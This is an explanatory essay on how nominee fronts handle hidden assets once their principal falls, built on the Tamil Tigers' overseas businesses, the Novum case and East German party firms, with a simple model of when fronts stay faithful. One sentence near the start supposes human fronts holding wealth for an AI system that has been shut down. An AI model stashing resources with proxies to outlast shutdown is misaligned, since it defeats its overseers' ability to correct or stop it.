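# What fronts do with hidden assets after their principal collapses or loses power

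## Fronts, principals and what keeps a front faithful

A front is a person or company that holds assets in its own name on behalf of a principal. The principal may be a ruler, a party, a company, an armed movement, or anyone else with wealth and a reason to keep their own name off it. While the principal is strong, the arrangement can work well enough, because the principal can reward loyalty and punish disloyalty. When a party dissolves, a dictator flees, or a company's home country loses a war, a front abroad may still own a fortune on paper that its real owner can no longer claim. The front must then decide what to do with it. People who held wealth for an AI system would face the same decision after its developers or a government had shut it down.

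One example is the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE, or Tamil Tigers), which fought for a separate Tamil state in Sri Lanka until the army destroyed it in May 2009. *The Sri Lankan Tamil Diaspora after the LTTE* (International Crisis Group, 2010) cites US officials' estimate that the movement earned $100–200 million a year during the war. Part of the money went into ordinary businesses abroad, including restaurants, grocers, jewellers and trucking firms. According to *How the overseas LTTE raised funds from the Tamil diaspora* (2023), a column in the Sri Lankan newspaper Daily FT, the Tigers ran these through front agents, or *benamis*, most of them relatives or close associates of prominent Tigers. Some fronts drew a salary, and some businesses passed on part of their profits. After the defeat, many fronts took the businesses for themselves, and some sold the buildings and kept the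 proceeds.

Ethirajan (2009) described the same drift within months of the defeat, and the Crisis Group heard that fundraisers from Canada to Cambodia had disappeared with large sums. Nobody counted the businesses, though, so we don't know what percentage "many" represents.

### Title in one name, control in another

A front arrangement separates legal title to an asset from control of it. Legal title is the ownership recorded by a land registry, share register or bank, while control is the power to decide what happens to the asset and who enjoys the income. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, calls the front the nominee and the principal the nominator. In FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons*, a nominee holds a role in a company on the instructions of a nominator, who has the more substantive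 claim to it. Many of these arrangements are legal and routine, such as a broker holding shares for clients.

The World Bank's *The Puppet Masters* (2011) distinguishes hired nominees from front men. A hired nominee lends their name for a fee, while a front man poses as the real owner and is chosen by the principal for who he is. In one test the Bank describes, a buyer paid $3,695 for a Nevada company with a nominee director in Panama, nominee shareholders and an online account at a major US bank, and supplied only a scanned driving licence with an out-of-date address. Of the 150 grand corruption cases the Bank reviewed, more than two-thirds involved a surrogate and nearly half involved informal front men.

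Several things tie a front to a principal, and most real arrangements use more than one.

The obvious way to keep a front faithful is to pay them. *Common Typologies of Abuse of Legal Persons and Arrangements*, part of the rulebook of the United Arab Emirates' central bank, describes a case in which the nominal owners of a software contractor drew a salary from the company they supposedly owned. Kenneth Rijock, a former money launderer whom the World Bank quotes, described large, continuing payments and an understanding that the front man would end up financially independent.

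Fear can also keep a front faithful. FATF mentions people in financial hardship who are paid to sign for bogus companies, often with no contract, and who may later be coerced into obeying. The Tigers' collectors intimidated donors abroad by threatening their relatives in Sri Lanka, and a front with family there could be threatened in the same way.

Documents also help the principal keep control of the front. In a trust declaration, which is usually secret, the front admits in writing to holding the assets for the principal. A power of attorney lets the principal run the company from behind the scenes. FATF, citing Nielson and Sharman's *Signatures for Sale* (2022), describes nominees who sign undated resignation letters in advance, so that the owner can dismiss them at will and even retroactively. A share transfer signed in blank works similarly. The front signs the transfer form but leaves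 the buyer's name and the date empty, and the principal keeps the form. Bearer shares need no such form, since they belong to whoever physically has the certificates.

Finally, kinship, friendship and shared belief can keep a front faithful. Rijock used to look through high-school yearbooks to work out who might be fronting for a criminal, because the bond so often went back to school. Augusto Pinochet, the former Chilean dictator, put foreign companies and accounts in his children's names, while a lawyer with ties to him controlled six more companies. The Tigers relied on shared belief for a practice called the special collection. Trusted supporters took out bank loans in their own names, sometimes against their houses, and handed over the cash to buy weapons. The Tigers' local branch then paid off the loans. The Daily FT columnist reports no defaults, which must have helped sustain supporters'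 belief.

### What a collapse removes

Collapse, in the sense used here, is the point at which the principal can no longer reliably reward or punish the front. The cause may be overthrow, dissolution, defeat, death or shutdown. Pay and threats therefore go first, more or less by definition, and fear can go quickly. One man in Toronto told the Crisis Group that after the defeat he went to his local Tiger collector's house to get his donations back. A year earlier, he said, he would have been too afraid. (The collector had gone, and had not been back for months.)

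The papers that secure a principal's claim to hidden assets outlast the principal but may change hands. The successor is whoever claims the assets after a collapse, usually a new government or a liquidator. A trust declaration protects the principal while it is in the principal's safe, but a successor who obtains it can use it as evidence to take the assets. Such papers figure in the dispute over Rudolfine Steindling and the Novum money, an East German case. A blank share transfer is even less predictable, because anyone who opens the safe can fill in a name.

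A collapse can also destroy the knowledge of who holds which assets. Ethirajan reported that only a very few Tiger leaders knew the full extent of the movement's assets, and that most of them died in the fighting. A front may then be the only living person who knows that the asset isn't really theirs.

Kinship and belief are the ties most likely to survive a principal's collapse, but they may no longer bind the front to anyone in particular. The remnant is whatever is left of the principal, whether heirs, an exile group or a renamed party, and there can be several. According to the Crisis Group, most Tamils abroad still wanted a separate state in 2010, but by 2023 a Daily FT columnist counted 35 to 40 overseas Tiger factions with no common authority. Even a scrupulous front would have had trouble working out whom to pay. Less scrupulous ones kept calling themselves Tiger functionaries while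 taking the assets for themselves, so a front's claim to be loyal is weak evidence that it is.

### Five outcomes

Once the principal has collapsed, a case can end in one of five ways:

- Keeping: the front treats the assets as its own.
- Staying faithful: the front holds, returns or spends the assets as the principal or its remnant wishes.
- Surrender: the front hands the assets to the successor, often in return for immunity or a share.
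- Loss to an intermediary: a bank, lawyer or trustee ends up with the assets, or loses them, and the front no longer has a choice to make.
- Unknown: nobody has established what happened.

A front who keeps a fortune and loses it to a court ten years later has still kept it in this sense, because the outcome describes what the front chose to do. Keeping is hard to distinguish from staying faithful, because a front who holds the money and waits looks the same in both cases, perhaps for decades, and may not have decided which to do.

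### A simple model of the choice

The following model comes from no published source and is deliberately crude. It has six quantities:

- V, the value of the assets
- p, the chance that the principal returns to power
- R, the reward a returning principal gives a faithful front
- S, the penalty a returning principal inflicts on a front who kept the assets
- L, the worth the front puts on its word, whether from conscience, belief or concern for its good name
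- c, the chance that a successor takes the assets anyway

A front who keeps the assets enjoys them unless the successor finds them, and suffers the penalty if the principal comes back. That is worth (1 − c)V − pS. A faithful front gets the reward if the principal comes back and has the satisfaction of a kept promise in any case, which is worth pR + L. Put the two side by side and move the penalty across, and the front stays faithful when

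p(R + S) + L ≥ (1 − c)V

Suppose the assets are worth 100, the successor has a one-in-five chance of getting them, the reward is 5, the penalty is 100, and the front values keeping its word at 10. The right-hand side is then 80 and the left-hand side is 105p + 10, so the front does better by staying faithful only if p is above about 0.67. That means it must think the principal is about twice as likely to return as not, and few fallen principals have so good a chance.

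Changing one thing at a time shows which quantities matter:

| Change from the example | Faith pays when p is at least |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| Reward rises from 5 to 50 | 0.47 |
| Penalty doubles to 200 | 0.34 |
| Front's word is worth 50 instead of 10 | 0.29 |
| Successor's chance rises to 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Assets, reward and penalty all ten times larger | 0.75 |
| Nobody left to punish (penalty of 0) | Never |

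The row with everything ten times larger also multiplies L by ten. Rewards and penalties can grow with the fortune, but keeping one's word probably does not matter ten times as much because the sum is ten times bigger. If so, a front who would faithfully look after a flat might not look after a bank. When p is zero, R and S drop out, and the front stays faithful only if L exceeds (1 − c)V. Laboratory experiments on trust suggest that L is above zero for many people, though the stakes in those experiments are much smaller.

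The front's third option is to surrender the assets to the successor. Suppose the principal is gone for good (p = 0), the successor is very likely to find the assets (c = 0.9), and the successor offers to let the front retain 20 of the 100. Keeping the assets is worth 10, since the front has a one-in-ten chance of holding on to 100. Staying faithful is also worth 10, the value of the front's word. Surrender is worth 20, so the front surrenders.

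That result depends on the successor being good at finding hidden assets. At c = 0.2 and with no prospect of the principal's return, keeping the assets for itself is worth 80 to the front, so it would surrender them only if the successor let it keep more than 80 of the 100. The result also depends on the principal being unlikely to return. If a returning principal would punish surrender as harshly as keeping the assets, a chance of return of about one in ten is enough to make staying faithful the better choice again.

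Investigators who spoke to the World Bank said that front men usually confess and cooperate when the police come. One added, "It's not like they're under a Mafia code." An informal front claims to be running his own business, so he cannot invoke bank secrecy or professional privilege. In the model's terms, a police visit moves c close to 1. But investigators meet only the fronts they have found, so their experience leaves out those for whom c stayed low, who have the best reason to keep the money.

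The model treats the choice as a single decision, but a front can wait, or can send the remnant a little money and keep the rest. It gives the successor no power to punish, though the threat of prison would make surrender more attractive. It covers only one front, although the first of several fronts to talk may raise c for all the others. It also takes p as given, but p is a belief that people have reason to manipulate. A Daily FT columnist, for example, alleges that a Swiss-based Tiger faction presented an impostor as the dead leader's daughter, partly to revive donations and partly to hold on to the assets it already had.

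### Self-enforcing agreements and the foreseen end

Economists have long studied promises that no court will enforce. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, defined a self-enforcing agreement as one in which each party decides alone whether to continue, and stops if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of continuing. The inequality above applies a version of that rule to a front whose principal has fallen. The gain from stopping is (1 − c)V, and the terms on the other side are the front's remaining reasons to continue. Telser's later book chapter of the same name opens with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler should not keep a promise once the reasons for it "no longer exist".

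Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, notes that almost all contracts combine self-enforcement with enforcement from outside. A trust declaration is a weak way to get outside enforcement, because a principal who takes it to court has to reveal the secret that the front was there to protect. The principal therefore has to rely mostly on the relationship itself. Jonathan Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) is the standard treatment of how a principal and an agent sustain informal promises over time, and Halac (2012) states the main constraint, which is that the value of the relationship limits what each side can credibly promise to pay. A principal who is losing power can credibly promise less and less. Halac studies what happens when the two sides do not share the same information about the relationship's value, which is surely the usual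 situation for a front abroad reading rumours about the capital.

The timing of rewards makes a collapse worse. Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studied a principal who can commit to the current agreement and an agent who can walk away from it. He proved that efficient sequences of agreements must, after a finite number of dates, reach the terms that are best for the agent. Rijock's front men likewise expected their reward, financial independence, to come later. If the principal falls before then, the front has done years of risky work for a reward that will not arrive, and may well see the assets as back pay.

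If both sides can foresee the end of the arrangement, cooperation may fail before then. Suppose they know it will end after twelve months. In the twelfth month the front has no future pay to lose, so it keeps the assets. The principal can work this out, so it has no reason to promise anything for that month. But then the front has no future pay to lose in the eleventh month either, and keeps the assets then. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first.

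This argument fails when the end is uncertain, because there is no known last month to start from. The front's choice still depends on how likely the arrangement is to last. Suppose a front earns 1 a month and could steal assets worth 50. If the arrangement has a 99% chance of surviving each month, expected future pay is 99 and the front stays loyal. If the chance drops to 90%, expected future pay is only 9, and the front takes the assets while the principal is still in office.

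A Daily FT columnist reports that Tiger operatives embezzled the proceeds of a Swiss fundraising drive held shortly before the group's defeat. When a newly reappointed overseas chief demanded detailed accounts in early 2009, the man then running the foreign branches resisted. This suggests, but does not establish, that operatives became less faithful as the Tigers weakened, since people running Tiger businesses had also siphoned off cash in better times.

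In theory, fronts can be more loyal than the strict argument predicts. *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (Radner, 1981) showed that a relationship with a fixed and known end can still deliver nearly the full benefits of cooperation, on average, if it lasts long enough and neither side pursues very small gains. That seems right for a front who could skim a little each month but doesn't. It is less reassuring when the front can take the whole fortune at once, because the gain is then large.

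## Rudolfine Steindling and the Novum money

Rudolfine Steindling was a Viennese businesswoman who, when East Germany collapsed, was the sole registered owner of two trading companies in East Berlin, Novum and its offshoot Transcarbon. Between late 1989 and early 1992 she withdrew the equivalent of about €237 million from their foreign accounts. The German authorities said both companies belonged to the Socialist Unity Party (SED), which had ruled East Germany, and that she was the party's front. Steindling agreed that she was a front but said her principal was the Communist Party of Austria (KPÖ), which had not collapsed.

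Litigation over the Novum money in Berlin and Zurich lasted about twenty years and left an unusually full record. The two main sources are a judgment of the canton of Zurich's high court (Obergericht des Kantons Zürich, *Urteil vom 20. März 2012*) and the final report of the commission that traced East German party assets (Deutscher Bundestag, *Schlussbericht der Unabhängigen Kommission zur Überprüfung des Vermögens der Parteien und Massenorganisationen*, 2006).

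### A private trader in a planned economy

Foreign trade was a state monopoly in East Germany, and most state companies could not sign contracts with foreign firms themselves. They had to go through a small number of authorised trading companies, and a Western firm that wanted to sell to East Germany needed one of these to represent it. Novum did this work on commission. It represented the Swiss chemicals group Ciba-Geigy, and it did particularly well as general agent for the Austrian steel group Voest-Alpine, which won a contract in 1981 to build a complete steelworks at Eisenhüttenstadt.

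The commissions arrived in Western currency, which East Germany badly needed. By October 1989 its senior planners were warning that it could pay its Western debts only by taking on new ones. According to the commission's report to the Deutscher Bundestag, Novum traded outside the official plan, and its foreign currency was at the special disposal of the SED's Central Committee.

Austrian communists owned Novum on paper from the start. Georg Knepler and Oswald Rein, both Austrian citizens and KPÖ members, founded it in 1951 with capital of 50,000 marks, and the later shareholders were also Austrians close to the party. Steindling, who had founded Transcarbon with Johann Hanzlicek in 1981, held all of Novum's shares from 1983 and was its sole manager from 1985.

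According to the German authorities, the SED sometimes traded through private companies fronted by trusted people to hide its own role. An Austrian communist would have suited this purpose well, being loyal to the cause and free to travel and bank in the West. The rival explanation is that the SED let the KPÖ run a profitable trading business as a discreet way of funding a fellow communist party. This is also conceivable, since Switzerland's Party of Labour admitted after 1989 that it had taken Soviet money.

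The SED relied on legal documents as well as shared belief. The commission found notarised declarations, going back to 1953, in which Novum's shareholders, including Steindling, stated in substance that they held their shares only in trust for Zentrag, an SED company. The party usually secured shares held by its trusted people this way. The Treuhand, the agency that privatised East Germany's state economy and also took charge of party assets, used a declaration from 1978 in its case. Steindling also signed a declaration that named Novum as the true owner of Transcarbon.

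### The freeze on party assets

The SED's leadership resigned together on 3 December 1989, and East Germans freely elected a parliament the following March. The people who had run the party's finances knew where the money was, but the new authorities did not. An order to freeze a particular account would usually come too late, because officials would first have to discover that the account existed.

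Section 20b of the East German Parties Act, in force from 1 June 1990, avoided this problem by freezing everything at once. No party or company connected with one could validly change its assets without official consent. The law also placed under trusteeship all assets that had existed on 7 October 1989 and whatever had since replaced them. The Treuhand was to return assets to their earlier owners where it could and spend the rest on public purposes in eastern Germany. A party could get back only what it could prove it had acquired properly under the rule of law. The unification treaty kept the provision in force after East Germany ceased to exist in October 1990.

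The freeze applied to Steindling whether or not anyone notified her. If Novum was an SED company, she lost the power to give away its money on 1 June 1990, even though the Treuhand knew nothing of the accounts and the commercial register still listed her as manager. The law made payments after that date invalid, so the successor could still claim the money years later from whoever had paid it out, but it did little to help the successor find hidden money.

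### From Vienna to Zurich and back again

Most of the money was in Vienna before the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. Novum and Transcarbon had held accounts at a large Austrian bank, the Österreichische Länderbank, since 1982. In the summer of 1990 Steindling approached the bank's chairman about a transaction, and the chairman passed it to his treasurer. The following spring the treasurer asked a director of the bank's Zurich subsidiary, BFZ Bankfinanz, what papers he would need to open accounts for the two companies.

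On 13 May 1991 the news magazine *Der Spiegel* named Steindling, Novum and Transcarbon in an article about attempts to save SED money from the Treuhand. The next day she signed the forms for the Zurich accounts without leaving Vienna. On them she named the companies themselves as the beneficial owners. The first 386 million schillings reached Novum's new account on 22 May.

The money then went in a circle, which the Obergericht des Kantons Zürich reconstructed from the bank records:

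1. The Länderbank debited Novum's or Transcarbon's account in Vienna and credited the sum to an account that BFZ held with it.
2. BFZ credited the same sum to the company's new account in Zurich. It often placed the money on deposit for a few weeks, back at the Länderbank.
3. When Steindling wanted cash, BFZ bought banknotes from the Länderbank and charged the company 0.25% in fees.
4. Steindling signed a receipt in Vienna, on a form with "Zürich" already printed on it, and the Länderbank kept the notes in its vault for her.
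5. She put most of the money into anonymous savings books and similar certificates, also at the Länderbank.

The bank recorded 51 of these withdrawals between 24 June 1991 and 4 February 1992, according to the court's tables, though the commission counted 62. Most were for 20 to 60 million schillings. Together they came to 1.76 billion schillings, or about €128 million, and the companies paid roughly half a million francs in fees.

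Hardly any of this money left the Länderbank. BFZ's director travelled to Vienna for the first withdrawal and later testified that he and Steindling left the room without the cash. In May 1991 the bank's ledgers listed the money as belonging to two East Berlin companies, but by February 1992 nearly all of it belonged to whoever held the savings books. Steindling could hand these to anyone without telling the bank or leaving a document behind. The savings books do not match the withdrawals by date or amount.

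The commission told the Treuhand on 26 November 1991 that Novum fell under the freeze, and the Treuhand issued its formal order on 14 January 1992. Steindling's last withdrawal from Novum is dated 10 January, four days before the order. She had also emptied Transcarbon's account by the time the Treuhand turned to that company.

### The Cantrade account

Novum also had money at two other Zurich banks, Bank Cantrade and Coutts. Between late 1989 and early 1992, about €109 million went from these two banks to some sixty others, with recipients in places including Israel, the Caribbean and Asia. The commission could not follow the transfers in Novum's books and saw no business reason for them. By 2006 it had not identified all the recipients.

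The Obergericht des Kantons Zürich's *Urteil vom 18. April 2018* (2018) gives more detail on Cantrade. It replaces names with letters but clearly concerns the same people. Steindling opened the account in 1982 and ran it for years without trouble. Her adviser at the bank regarded her as highly respected in Vienna and assumed that Novum was hers.

On 11 June 1990, ten days after the freeze took effect, the account received DM 66.9 million from the East German state bank that handled foreign payments. The money came from an investment that Novum had largely funded in 1986, in effect lending hard currency to the state. Steindling told her adviser that East Germany was repaying part of a loan from the KPÖ.

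That December she told the bank to hold the post addressed to Novum in Berlin. The next day the bank moved almost DM 20 million from Novum's account to an internal account, changed it into schillings, and paid her 140 million schillings in cash. The Treuhand called this plain embezzlement. In 2016 the Zurich district court found the size of the payment unusual but noted that she had controlled much larger sums for years and that Novum had sent money to offshore companies long before 1989. Some of the €109 million may therefore have been moved in the course of Novum's usual business, though that doesn't establish that the transfers were proper.

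### Whose front was she?

Steindling and Novum challenged the Treuhand's orders before the administrative court in Berlin. They did not deny that the trust declarations existed, but said that all of them were shams and that Steindling had held the shares only for the KPÖ. By their account, both the commercial register and the secret papers named the wrong owner.

The court believed them in 1996. The judges saw no sign that the SED and the shareholders had behaved like principal and trustee, and no proof that the SED had received the declarations. The second point was reasonable, since a declaration the SED never received would have given it very little protection.

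The commission's staff then found further evidence of Novum's tie to the SED, which also suggested that Steindling's lawyers had tampered with files on a large scale. On 23 September 2003 the higher administrative court reversed the ruling. It found fraud in the proceedings, criminal manipulation of notarial files and obstruction of evidence, and it concluded that Novum was an SED company disguised almost perfectly as a KPÖ one. The Federal Administrative Court refused a further appeal on 14 October 2004, and in March 2006 Steindling and Transcarbon withdrew their parallel lawsuits.

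The tampering is strong evidence against her account, because someone whose case was supported by genuine papers would have less reason to tamper with them. But it doesn't establish where all the money came from, and a few facts do fit the KPÖ story.

The SED made Novum share its Voest-Alpine commission with Transinter, a company in East Germany's semi-secret trading network. BFZ argued that such a split made sense only if the two companies' profits went to different recipients. The Zurich judges accepted that this might be right, but found it more significant that the SED could order the split at all.

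Bank Austria, which absorbed the Länderbank in 1991, later said that KPÖ firms had paid sham commissions to Novum and Transcarbon on a large scale between 1982 and 1989. If that is true, part of the money in Vienna came from the KPÖ's own businesses, and each party could have had a fair claim to a share of it.

The Zurich judges never decided whether Novum had traded for the SED or the KPÖ. In their view the freeze covered Novum either way, because a private company could have entered a monopoly trade only if it was close to the SED. The finding that the SED was the principal therefore rests on the Berlin judgment of 2003.

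### Why the banks had to pay again

BFZ had paid €128 million to the person listed in the register as manager. The Treuhand sued the bank anyway in 1994 and eventually won the whole sum.

The reasoning starts from ordinary debt law, under which a bank owes its customer the balance of an account and still owes it after paying the wrong person. Under section 20b, Steindling could open accounts for the companies and move their money from Vienna to Zurich, because the companies still owned it. But she could not validly withdraw it in cash, because that much cash could easily disappear. The bank in Zurich therefore still legally owed the balances, and the Treuhand, as trustee, could demand them.

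BFZ's standard terms put the risk of this kind of mistake on the customer. Under Swiss law, a bank cannot rely on such a clause if one of its executives was grossly negligent, and judges may disregard it for lesser faults too. The Obergericht des Kantons Zürich considered this almost a textbook example of a suspicious transaction. There was no reason for the money to pass through Zurich, and the customer wanted receipts for cash that she immediately redeposited. Any senior banker in 1991 also knew that private companies in East Germany did not accumulate tens of millions of francs. The bank could have asked Steindling for a clearance from the Treuhand, or described the case to the Treuhand without naming her.

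Bank Austria had promised to cover its subsidiary's losses and took over the defence. It argued that the Treuhand had held the 1978 trust declaration since May 1991 but had not warned BFZ or removed Steindling as manager until the summer of 1992. The judges replied that Novum's status was still in dispute at the time, and that BFZ, unlike the Treuhand, could see how large the balances were.

Bank Austria also objected that the Treuhand was collecting the same money twice. In January 2009 Steindling had settled a separate lawsuit by paying the Treuhand about €106 million, and Bank Austria said this was the cash she had withdrawn through BFZ. The judges accepted that in economic terms it apparently was. But Steindling and the Treuhand had agreed to count the payment only toward the claims over Cantrade and the other Zurich bank, and a debtor may choose which debt she is paying. The judges added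 that BFZ could have had her deposits frozen for its own benefit but had not.

In 2008 the district court awarded only the withdrawal fees, about €319,000. The high court granted the full claim in 2010. After a procedural appeal overturned that judgment, the high court granted the full claim again on 20 March 2012, with 5% interest from June 1994. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the 2012 judgment on 8 April 2013.

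The claim over Cantrade was harder to win. The district court dismissed it in December 2016, according to the 2018 judgment of the Obergericht des Kantons Zürich. Cantrade had known its customer for eight years, and its account was a working business account, whereas BFZ's had existed only to be emptied. The judges also warned against hindsight, since a Berlin court had missed the SED connection as late as 1996. The Treuhand argued that any serious bank should have checked, after the change of regime, who could still sign for an East German company. The dismissal did not stand, and Julius Baer, Cantrade's successor, paid about 150 million francs in 2020.

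### Who ended up with what

The successor did remarkably well, mostly at the banks' expense.

| Source of the Treuhand's receipts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Remaining balances and loan claims, secured by 2006 | about €32 million |
| Steindling, under the settlement of January 2009 | about €106 million |
| BFZ, under the judgment upheld in 2013 | €128 million, plus about €120 million in interest |
| Julius Baer, in 2020 | about 150 million francs |

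The interest on the BFZ judgment is a calculated figure, based on 5% simple interest from June 1994 to April 2013. Even without Julius Baer, the receipts total more than €380 million, compared with the €237 million that Steindling took out. Much of the difference is interest, and some is the double recovery that Bank Austria complained about.

Most of the money the successor received came from the banks' own funds, so it is little guide to what the front did. Tracing the original money requires starting again from the €237 million.

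The largest sum with a known destination is one billion schillings, about €73 million, which Steindling deposited in her own name at the canton-owned Zürcher Kantonalbank. The commission dates the deposit to 1994, but according to the high court the Treuhand had already frozen her accounts there in October 1992. By 2006 the deposit had grown with interest to about €100 million. She almost certainly used it to pay the €106 million in 2009.

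Bank Austria said that another €42.5 million of the withdrawals had gone to back taxes that the Austrian tax authorities demanded from KPÖ companies. It argued that this was a proper repayment because the same companies had earlier paid the sham commissions to Novum and Transcarbon. No court in Zurich tested the claim. The judges held that they could only order the money returned to the Treuhand, which would then have to decide under German law whether the debt was genuine.

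If both figures are right and do not overlap, about €122 million remains, or roughly half of what she took out. That sum includes the transfers to about sixty banks. The commission knew some of the recipients by 2006, but neither it nor the courts published an account of who ended up with the money.

### Did she keep it?

The simplest reading is that Steindling kept the money. Her principal had lost power, few people knew about the accounts, and she made a traceable fortune untraceable. She put a billion schillings in her own name, then fought her principal's successor for seventeen years and paid only after it had frozen her deposit.

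Each of these facts also fits a loyal front, who would hold the assets in her own name anyway and have as much reason as a thief to hide them from the principal's successor. Her silence about the recipients also proves little, since naming the KPÖ would have invited the Treuhand to sue it. Cantrade's successor told the Zurich court that Austrian prosecutors had dropped a criminal case against Steindling in 1994 for lack of suspicion. That decision is mildly in her favour, but the prosecutors made it nine years before the Berlin judges found that someone had tampered with the files.

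The view that Steindling stayed loyal to the KPÖ rests mainly on the tax payments, since someone who meant to keep everything had no obvious reason to pay another company's tax bill. But the claim that she made these payments comes from a bank that stood to save €42.5 million if the judges believed it. Even if she did make them, it may have been in return for the KPÖ's support, which she needed because her whole defence in Berlin was that the KPÖ owned Novum.

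It is also hard to treat this as loyalty after a collapse, because the KPÖ still existed and could presumably have sued or exposed Steindling in Vienna, where she lived. If the party really was her principal, she was an ordinary front whose principal had survived, and her good behaviour is almost no evidence of how fronts act after their principals fall.

She might instead have been loyal to what remained of the SED, renamed the Party of Democratic Socialism (PDS). *Der Spiegel* connected her with the PDS's efforts to save party money in May 1991. A year later, the PDS signed away all its foreign assets to the Treuhand and promised to help find them. It then gave very little help, so its private wishes may have differed from its public position. But a front who followed the public position would have handed the money over in 1992, and Steindling fought for it until 2009.

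A mixture of the five outcomes seems most likely. Steindling surrendered the part that the Treuhand had already frozen, somewhat under a third of the original sum. She may have spent some of the rest on the KPÖ's companies, which would count as staying faithful, but this is unproven. What she did with most of the remainder is unknown.

Steindling's surrender seems to fit the simple model. The successor was almost certain to get the frozen deposit, so she had little to gain by holding out. The €106 million she paid in 2009 was close to what the frozen account must have held by then. The successor had little chance of getting the rest, and there is no record that she voluntarily repaid any of it.

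## The 160 firms that held East German party money in 1990

Steindling was one front among many. In the spring of 1990 the SED, by then renamed the PDS, began moving money into newly founded companies whose owners on paper were private citizens. The UKPV, the German commission that investigated Novum, spent years tracing these companies. It published a list of the firms it had tied to the party and what became of each. Such lists are rare, and this one includes fronts who behaved well or failed quietly as well as any who stole.

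The UKPV's *Bericht der Unabhängigen Kommission zur Überprüfung des Vermögens der Parteien und Massenorganisationen* (1998) lists the firms in an annex. Of the 164 entries, 46 are older party businesses, including printing works, publishers and Novum. The other 118 date from after October 1989, most from 1990, though some are old party businesses in a new legal form.

### A party that changed its name to keep its property

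In December 1989 a special congress of the SED debated whether the party should dissolve itself. Gregor Gysi, the new chairman, warned that if it did, its property would belong to nobody, and several new parties would probably go to court over which was the heir. The delegates renamed the party instead, and it set up a working group to protect its assets.

The party, the principal in this case, was weakened but survived. It lost control of the state, and its membership fell from about 2.3 million to 350,000 by June 1990. But it won 16% of the vote in East Germany's free election in March 1990, and from that December it had seats in the parliament of united Germany. It could still hand out jobs and money, though it could no longer send the police after a disloyal front.

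At the end of 1989 the party held more than six billion East German marks. By August 1991 only DM 206 million was left for the Treuhand. About half of the original sum went to the state budget shortly before the election. According to the UKPV, the party still kept much of its say over how the state spent this money, and some of it came back to party-owned publishers as subsidies from the culture ministry.

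### How the loans worked

Party officials and trusted supporters founded limited companies, many of them from the party's guest houses, training schools, holiday homes and car pools. Many were hotels, car dealers, travel agents and print shops. The party lent these companies about DM 240 million in operating funds, according to the commission's final report to the Bundestag. It also lent the founders the money to pay for their shares.

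In return, the founders signed notarised trust declarations, as Steindling had. These gave the party an unlimited right to instruct them and bound them to absolute secrecy, so the party remained the real owner. According to the commission, the scheme was meant to make party property look private and to give former officials a lasting income. The income also tied the founders to the party, since someone who ran a hotel for it could lose their livelihood by breaking with it.

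Founders could control far more money than their stakes were worth. At the Belvedere-Hotel company in Berlin, founded in April 1990, trustees held shares worth DM 75,000, and the party lent the company DM 33 million. Treuveg, a Berlin property manager, had the same trustee stake and a loan of DM 32.4 million. These two firms account for more than a quarter of the money.

The party's real security was the trust declaration, because the loan agreements gave it little protection. The UKPV found that the loans carried at most 3.25% interest, that some carried none, and that many ran for 100 years. If the party could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, a promise to repay 100 marks in a century without interest would have been worth less than one mark at the time of the loan. Even with 3.25% interest paid each year, it would have been worth only about 65 marks. A founder could therefore have claimed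 the firm, repaid the loan on its agreed terms and still gained substantially.

### How the commission found the fronts

On 30 May 1990 the party's executive signed two trust agreements with someone who had long held its companies abroad. That night East Germany's prime minister, Lothar de Maizière, and his cousin Thomas drafted a law to freeze party assets. In *Bilanz mit Fragezeichen*, Fischer (2010) relays de Maizière's account that he gave the text to the president of parliament the next morning. The deputies passed it that day, and it took effect on 1 June. They had only a vague idea of how rich the party was and knew nothing of its many companies.

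The freeze did not stop people from founding companies. More than 40 of the 118 newer firms were founded on or after 1 June 1990. The law set no criminal penalty for violating the freeze, which the commission later considered a mistake. The commission started with ten unpaid members, no staff and no budget, and according to the minutes of its fifth meeting, in July 1990, it could not cope with the work.

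The commission became effective only after unification in October 1990, when it got a permanent secretariat, which had 85 employees at its peak. Auditors went through the party's books and its banks' records, looking for payments to companies and individuals. The party appeared to cooperate until the autumn of 1991 and then stopped. In February 1992 investigators searched its headquarters and all its regional offices in the east. This was the largest of the searches the commission arranged, which covered more than 50 sites in all.

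A payment could lead investigators to a firm, but they still had to show that its owners held it for the party. According to the final report to the Bundestag, in several cases they could prove this only by searching notaries' offices. The founders had promised to keep quiet, but the party had wanted its security notarised, so the notaries had records of the arrangement.

Once the commission had its evidence, the Treuhand issued a formal order declaring that the firm fell under the freeze. At the commission's urging, it also put its own managers into the firms. The parties, their organisations and their companies brought more than 400 lawsuits against such measures, and the Treuhand won most of them at the interim stage. Courts reviewed almost all the orders against PDS firms and, according to the final report, overturned none of them.

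### What became of the 118 newer firms

The annex to the UKPV report gives the firms' status in 1998. The count below assigns a subsidiary its parent's outcome if the annex does not list a separate one.

| Outcome by 1998 | Firms |
|---|---|
| Sold, or in the process of sale | 32 |
| Released from trusteeship, often under an agreement | 12 |
| Liquidated, or in liquidation | 38 |
| Insolvent, or dissolved for lack of assets | 30 |
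| Treuhand's order lifted | 2 |
| Other or undecided | 4 |

More than half of the firms ended in liquidation or insolvency. Some still had assets to hand over, and a few did well. Five hotel companies, for instance, together brought in DM 28 million, against party loans of about DM 22 million. But the Treuhand's successor agency expected to lose about DM 100 million of the money the party had lent to its companies.

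The commission blamed part of this loss on managers who were committed supporters of the party but could not run a business. Other firms could not compete. The commission could not rule out that managers had siphoned off money, for the party or for other purposes, but it gave no figure. A principal who picks fronts for their loyalty has fewer capable people to choose from, and here incompetence may well have lost more money than theft.

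Some managers bought their firms from the Treuhand. This was awkward for the commission, because a buyer who had been a front for the party might be paying with party money that was still hidden. When a known front offered the best price and promised the most jobs, the commission in cases of doubt gave more weight to keeping the firm out of the party's reach.

### Did the founders admit the trust?

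The annex marks 61 of the 118 firms as held at least partly through trustees. It doesn't show how many of these trustees admitted the arrangement, how many hid it for the party and how many claimed the firm as their own, because it tracks companies rather than people and doesn't record what the founders told the investigators.

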